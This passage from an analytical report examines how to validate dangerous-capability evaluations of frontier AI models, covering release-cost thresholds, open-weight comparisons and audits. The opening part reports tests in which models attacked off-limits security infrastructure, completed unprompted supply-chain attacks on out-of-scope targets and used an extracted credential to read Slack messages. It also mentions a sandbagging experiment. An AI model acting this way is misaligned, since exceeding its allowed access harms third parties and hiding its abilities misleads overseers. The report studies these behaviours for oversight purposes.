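| OpenAI's traps based on the Hugging Face breach: runs in which the model attacked off-limits targets | 56% | 0% |
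| OpenAI's simulated coding work: serious flags per 100,000 tasks | 135 | 63 |
| UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks: runs in which the model completed one | 6.3% | 29.2% |

For the first test, OpenAI ran the model without its usual cyber safeguards on the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave it a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate as 48% in what appears to be the same evaluation.) Sol's high score is some evidence that the test measures a real tendency, because Sol had taken part in the actual breach. Astra's zero is harder to interpret, because OpenAI had trained Astra with a particular focus on respecting security restrictions. The test therefore covers a failure that the company already knew about and was trying to remove.

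The second row comes from the simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The security company Socket, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, points out that the overall improvement hid the fact that Astra had more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. One of Astra's serious flags was for extracting a service's credential and using it to read Slack messages.

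UK AISI published the third test on 28 September. The Next Web reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, for example by tampering with a widely used open-source package.

A rate of completed attacks depends on how often the model tries and how often it succeeds. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, a figure invented for illustration, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of those attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost exactly 29.2% and 6.3%. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than Sol, only better at it. Astra is in fact more skilled. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that on real, off-the-shelf software with no planted flaws, success on easy challenges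 rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not be reliable. Whether an attack succeeded because of inclination or skill matters to the developer, though not to the potential victims, because training a model to respect its limits addresses only inclination.

Simulation leaves out most of what determines real harm. In a real attack, the people who maintain the package might spot the change, and the developer's monitoring might stop the agent first. The result also assumes a situation in which an attack is useful and possible. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 offers such an opening. The expected rate of completed attacks is then

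0.292 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 2.9 per 100,000 tasks

and if monitoring stops nine in ten, it is about 0.3 per 100,000. Nobody has measured either of these assumed figures, and the answer changes in proportion to each. A model that recognised the simulation might also attack more or less often than it would in real use.

None of the three tests is good evidence on whether criminals would have caused a disaster with an unrestricted Astra, because the tests concern a model that exceeds its instructions. The limits on Astra's advanced functions are meant mainly to stop people who would instruct it to attack.

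### Open-weight models as a comparison group

Open-weight models are the closest thing to an unrestricted release for studying misuse by people. A developer may train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and no company can monitor or cut off a copy on a private computer. If an open-weight model is about as capable as a restricted one, its misuse may indicate how people would have misused the restricted model without the restrictions.

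UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that two open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. If that lag holds, open-weight models comparable to GPT-5.3-Codex would appear between June and September 2026, ones comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and ones comparable to Astra between January and April 2027. The estimate supports OpenAI's February prediction that powerful cyber abilities would spread quickly.

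An evaluator would first record a forecast of the harm the restricted model would cause if it were released without restrictions. The evaluator would then decide how close the scores of the restricted and open-weight models must be for the comparison to hold, before giving both models the same private tasks, tools and token budget. Finally, the evaluator would compare attacks before and after the open-weight model's release, and check the change against the forecast.

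Take the ransomware scenario of 2,000 attempts and 128 successes a year, and a forecast that unrestricted access would raise successes by half, to 192. Suppose that a comparable open-weight model comes out six months later and that criminals succeed 150 times in the following year. The forecast looks too high. But defenders had six months to prepare, and some of them had the restricted model to help find flaws. If their work cut the success rate of every attack by a fifth, the forecast for that year should have been

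192 × 0.8 ≈ 154

and 150 is almost exactly right. The harm from an open-weight model is the harm of a later release, into a world that has had time to defend itself. If defences have improved, it will understate what an immediate release would have done.

The users also differ. Running a large model privately takes hardware and some expertise, which may deter beginners, but skilled criminals may prefer it because nobody can read their requests. A closed model without safeguards would have been easier to use and might have attracted more people, so the open-weight record could also understate the danger for this reason. It could overstate the danger if safeguards on closed models pushed attackers towards the open one. Some of those attackers would otherwise have used another company's model, so the open release would have changed which tools they used without increasing their attacks.

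The weakest part of the comparison is attributing misuse to a particular model. A company can search its own logs for misuse, but a model running on a criminal's computer leaves no record with its developer. If investigators identify the model in only 5% of the attacks that used it, three known cases could mean 60 attacks. A low count of known misuse is therefore poor evidence that an open-weight model is harmless, or that a restricted model of similar ability would have been. The total number of attacks is a better outcome measure because nobody has to work out which model each attacker used. Police and insurers would have to count attacks the same way throughout the study period, and the evaluator would have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the open release.

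Closed models with different access terms offer a second comparison. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 more widely to its customers, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners. If investigators found little serious misuse of GPT-5.5, restricting a model of that ability to partners might be stricter than necessary when good filters are available. However, access to both models was restricted, so this comparison would not show what happens without restrictions.

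An evaluator who wants to use open-weight models to check OpenAI's Critical rating of Astra may have only until January 2027 to record a forecast.

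## Setting the threshold and having the evidence checked

A developer has to decide whether to release each new model before the evidence from earlier ones is complete. It can't wait for a fully validated test, so it needs a way to act on an uncertain estimate of the probability of harm.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a model causes severe harm if the developer releases it without restrictions. Let H be the cost of that harm and R the cost of restricting the model, including the benefits that users lose. If the restriction prevents the harm completely, the developer should expect a cost of p × H from releasing the model and R from restricting it. Restricting is the cheaper choice when

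p × H > R, or p > R ÷ H

The cut-off is the cost of the restriction divided by the cost of the harm, so a $1 billion restriction set against a $200 billion disaster gives a cut-off of 0.5%. All the figures have to cover the same period, because a three-month delay costs less than a permanent ban but also removes only three months of risk.

Safeguards that prevent only a share e of the harm raise the cut-off to R ÷ (e × H). At the costs above, the cut-off is 1.1% if safeguards prevent 90% of the harm and 2% if they prevent half. The developer should also compare different restrictions. At a 5% risk, an unrestricted release costs 50 on average. Safeguards that cost 10 and prevent half the harm reduce the total to 35, but withholding the model would be better still if that cost 30.

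The rule also determines how accurate a test has to be. In the invented table of 100 models used to define precision, 40% of the flagged models and 2.5% of the others were harmful. With a cut-off of 10%, the developer should restrict the flagged models and release the rest. With a cut-off of 1%, it should restrict all 100, so the test would make no difference. A test is useful only if the cut-off lies between its false omission rate and its precision. At a cut-off of 1%, the developer should act on a flag even if 98 in 100 flags are wrong, but should not release a model that passes if 2 in 100 passes are wrong.

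### When the risk is uncertain

A developer rarely has a single figure for p. It might think there is an 80% chance that the true risk is 0.2% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.16%

which is above the 1% cut-off, so the developer should restrict the model even though the risk is probably only 0.2%. The less likely figure decides the matter because it is so much larger.

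More evidence would also be valuable here. If a study could reveal the true risk, the developer would release the model at an expected cost of 2 when the risk was 0.2%, and restrict it at a cost of 10 when the risk was 5%. The average cost would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, compared with 10 for restricting the model regardless, so the study would be worth up to 6.4. The developer therefore has a good reason to restrict the model for now and pay for the study.

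### How much a harmless record proves

Developers can point to earlier models that they released without restrictions and that did no severe harm. If n comparable releases have caused none, the highest risk u that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

| Releases without harm | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
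| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, twenty harmless releases are compatible with a risk of almost 14% per release, far above a 1% cut-off. Ruling out a risk of 1% or more would take 299 harmless releases, or about 60 years for a developer that released five comparable models a year.

Few releases are comparable, since many models had safeguards and a weaker model provides little evidence about a stronger one. Models from the same family also provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 20 models came from two families of ten, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, they would provide less evidence than four independent models, and the upper bound would be above 50%.

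The cost rule calls for an average estimate of the risk, not an upper bound, and that average depends on what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose one developer starts out considering every level of risk from 0% to 100% equally likely. After 20 harmless releases, its estimate is 1 ÷ 22, or about 4.5%. Another starts with an estimate of 0.5%, held as firmly as if it came from 200 earlier cases, and after 20 harmless releases its estimate is 1 ÷ 220, or about 0.45%. With a 1% cut-off, the first should restrict its next model and the second should release it, although their records are identical. The second developer's low estimate comes almost entirely from other evidence, such as capability tests and studies of attackers, so release history alone can't justify an unrestricted release when the cut-off is low.

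### Learning by releasing

Lenders also see outcomes only for the people they accept, and they can afford to learn by making some bad loans. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, shows that the best policy in this position is to use a threshold that becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), where all applicants look alike. Accepting an applicant who succeeds earns 1 − c, accepting one who fails loses c, and rejecting one earns nothing. If the decision-maker knows the chance of success, it should accept whenever that chance is above c, which is the cost rule in another form. With costs of 10 and 1,000, a harmless release gains 10 and a harmful one loses 990 overall, so c is 0.99 and the developer should release a model if it is more than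 99% likely to be harmless.

If the chance of success is unknown, the value of the best policy is

V(n, p̂) = the larger of 0 and p̂ − c + γ × (average value after one more outcome)

Here n is the amount of evidence so far, p̂ is the estimated chance of success, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The last term is the value of continuing, which includes the benefit of making later decisions with better information. It can make accepting an applicant worthwhile even when p̂ is slightly below c. Each new outcome changes the estimate less than the one before, so this benefit shrinks and the threshold rises towards c. Since all applicants look alike and a rejection produces no new evidence, a decision-maker who rejects one applicant will reject all the others too and learn nothing more.

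In an invented example, a lender with c = 0.8 is considering a new group of borrowers. There is an even chance that 95% of them repay, which would earn 0.15 per loan, or that only 60% do, which would lose 0.2 per loan. On average, each loan loses 0.025. But if ten loans are enough to show which rate is true, the lender can expect to lose 0.25 on those ten and earn 7.5 on the next 100, which it will make only if the rate is 95%.

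This argument is much weaker for dangerous AI models. In Wei's model, the loss from a failure is limited, and the decision-maker carries on with a better estimate. A developer can't make up for thousands of deaths by judging its next model more accurately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar point about other industries, which improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. Irreversible or global harm would remove the opportunity to learn this way.

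Developers also learn very little about a rare harm from releases until it happens. If the true risk were 1% per release, a developer that made 299 unrestricted releases should expect about three disasters and would have only a 5% chance of having none. And Wei assumes the chance of success stays the same, whereas each generation of AI models is more capable than the last.

Wei's policy is lenient when there is little evidence and grows stricter as evidence accumulates. But when a single error could be catastrophic, a developer should start with tight restrictions and relax them as evidence comes in from simulations, trials and limited access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists staged access as an example of a safety measure, where developers start with vetted users and expand access as they monitor the results.

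### The dispute over precaution

When Anthropic and OpenAI added biological safeguards in 2025, they argued that they couldn't rule out a serious danger. The preamble to the European Commission's Code supports this reasoning, recognising the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. The cost rule leads to a similar conclusion without a special principle. Even a small chance that the risk is high can justify restricting the model if a disaster would do far more harm than the restriction, especially since a developer can lift a restriction later but can't undo a disaster.

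Critics reply that unproven restrictions do harm. Network defenders lose a tool that would have found flaws, and biologists get no answers to legitimate questions. Nobody records the attacks the defenders would have stopped or the treatments the biologists would have developed, which is why Wei calls the loss from rejecting an applicant "unknowable". Results can also never show that a restriction was wrong, because a year without a disaster looks like success. One disaster is enough to discredit a release, so leaders who fear blame have a reason to restrict too much.

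The critics are right that "we can't rule it out" doesn't work as a threshold. Tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, and no developer has 299 comparable releases, so that threshold would justify restricting every model, whatever its score.

Precaution can also be a reason not to restrict a model. Withholding a cyber model, for example, could leave hospitals and power companies less able to defend themselves. If that raised the chance of another disaster of the same size by half a percentage point, the expected harm from restriction would rise by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and the cut-off would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

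The case for precaution is therefore strong when a restriction loses little and the possible harm is enormous, as with a filter that blocks a narrow range of questions about pathogens. It is much weaker when the restriction causes large losses or nobody has tried to measure them. Developers publish a great deal about p and very little about R, although the cut-off depends on R as much as on H. They could estimate R by counting the legitimate requests that their filters refuse and by running the waiting-list trial of security firms described earlier.

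A precaution should also have a review date and, as with the biological safeguards, a stated result that would end it. The European Commission's Code requires a developer that considers a model's risks acceptable to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, but it doesn't require a developer that restricts a model to describe the conditions under which the restriction would no longer be justified.

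### What a validation record should contain

An outsider can't reconstruct a release decision years later from a published score. The developer has to keep a record from the start:

| What to record | What it helps to establish | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of harm with and without safeguards | Whether the predictions came true | An outside body that holds a copy |
| Model version, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule | Whether the score measured the ability | Evaluators with access to the same model |
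| The cut-off, and the costs of harm and restriction behind it | Whether the threshold was sensible | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |
| The decision, who made it, and any reasons besides the score | Whether the test influenced the decision | Auditors who can read internal documents |
| When each safeguard was active, and for whom | Which outcomes came from restricted use | Auditors who can read the logs |
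| How the developer searched for harm, and what share it expected to find | Whether "no known harm" means little harm | Police, intelligence agencies and insurers |
| Known misses, near misses and later test results | How often the test has been wrong | A regulator that compares several companies |
| The evidence that would end a restriction, and a review date | Whether a precaution is still justified | Anyone, if the developer publishes it |

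The developer should add dated corrections instead of replacing old entries, because a forecast revised after the event is useless for validation.

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code already have to produce much of this. By the time they put a model on the market, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on how they ran and scored each evaluation and how they drew out the model's abilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, which is close to forecasting Y1 and Y0 separately. Companies must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years. They don't have to report what is lost when a model is restricted.

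### Developers as their own examiners

The company that benefits from a release usually also builds the test, decides how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, sets the threshold and interprets the result. This can bias the outcome even if the staff are honest, because they may look for faults in the test when the score is inconveniently high and stop looking when it is low. The company also has some incentive to overstate the danger, because calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is.

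The usual remedy is to have outsiders check the developer's work. They can check procedure, meaning whether the developer did what it had promised or what the law requires, or predictive validity, meaning whether its forecasts matched later events. Passing a check of procedure doesn't establish predictive validity, because a developer can follow its procedures perfectly while using a test that predicts nothing.

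In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, rated the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part most closely connected with validity. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies actually do, and that they rated whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The scores are therefore useful evidence of how little companies have promised, but they don't show whether any company's test is accurate.

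Outside evaluators who test the model itself can find errors in measurement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the model's full internal workings and allows evaluators to train it further. Further training matters because it restored the hidden abilities in the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues.

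Charnock and colleagues argue that more access would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. More access also increases the risk of leaks, though they think safeguards used in other industries can limit this. Access is often poor now. For example, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. But even unlimited access would improve only the first step in the inference from score to harm.

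### What the EU Code requires

The Code is voluntary. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of that chapter describe the Code as a tool developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. The first applies if they search early and find nobody suitable, in which case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which requires, among other things, that it score no higher on relevant benchmarks.

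The second exception depends on past assessments being valid. A model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. As the zero-harm bounds show, a few years without observed harm are weak evidence that a model is safe. If the tests missed a danger in the reference model, the new model may have the same danger and be exempt from outside evaluation.

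Most of the Code's requirements concern procedure. It does require evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that their results can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. But a developer may demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is, without comparing any result with a later event.

Two of the Code's provisions come closer to testing predictive validity. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for uncertainties, and the European Commission gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example. A developer can't estimate that accuracy without checking its old assessments against what happened, although the Code doesn't specify how. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached.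 Anyone with access to those estimates can check them without waiting for a disaster, but they are forecasts of capability rather than harm.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and shared records

Illinois's audits begin in 2028. To test the predictive validity of a company's evaluations, and not just whether the company followed its own safety framework, auditors would need forecasts that the company recorded before its releases. A company that starts recording forecasts only in 2028 will have none for the first auditors to compare with outcomes.

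Evaluators who work inside a company could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The commitment guarantees only access, but embedded evaluators could watch a forecast being made, see the model without its safeguards, and monitor the logs after release. This would let them test predictions about misuse attempts, safeguard failures and behaviour during internal use. To be credible, they would need the freedom to publish unfavourable findings, and someone other than the company would have to decide whether to renew their contracts.

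No single company will release enough models for its evaluators to check a low cut-off. If 12 companies each released five comparable, unrestricted models a year and shared their records, they would reach 299 releases in about five years, instead of the 60 years one company would need. The companies' models would differ, and every company would have to define and search for harm in the same way, but a shared record would still be much more informative than 12 separate ones.

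The AI Office is well placed to keep such a record. Companies that sign the Code send it their risk estimates and report serious incidents to it, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Office could compare the estimates with the incidents, at least where companies express their estimates as probabilities. That would directly test predictive validity for released models, mostly with their safeguards on. The Code does not require this comparison, which would take skilled staff. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.
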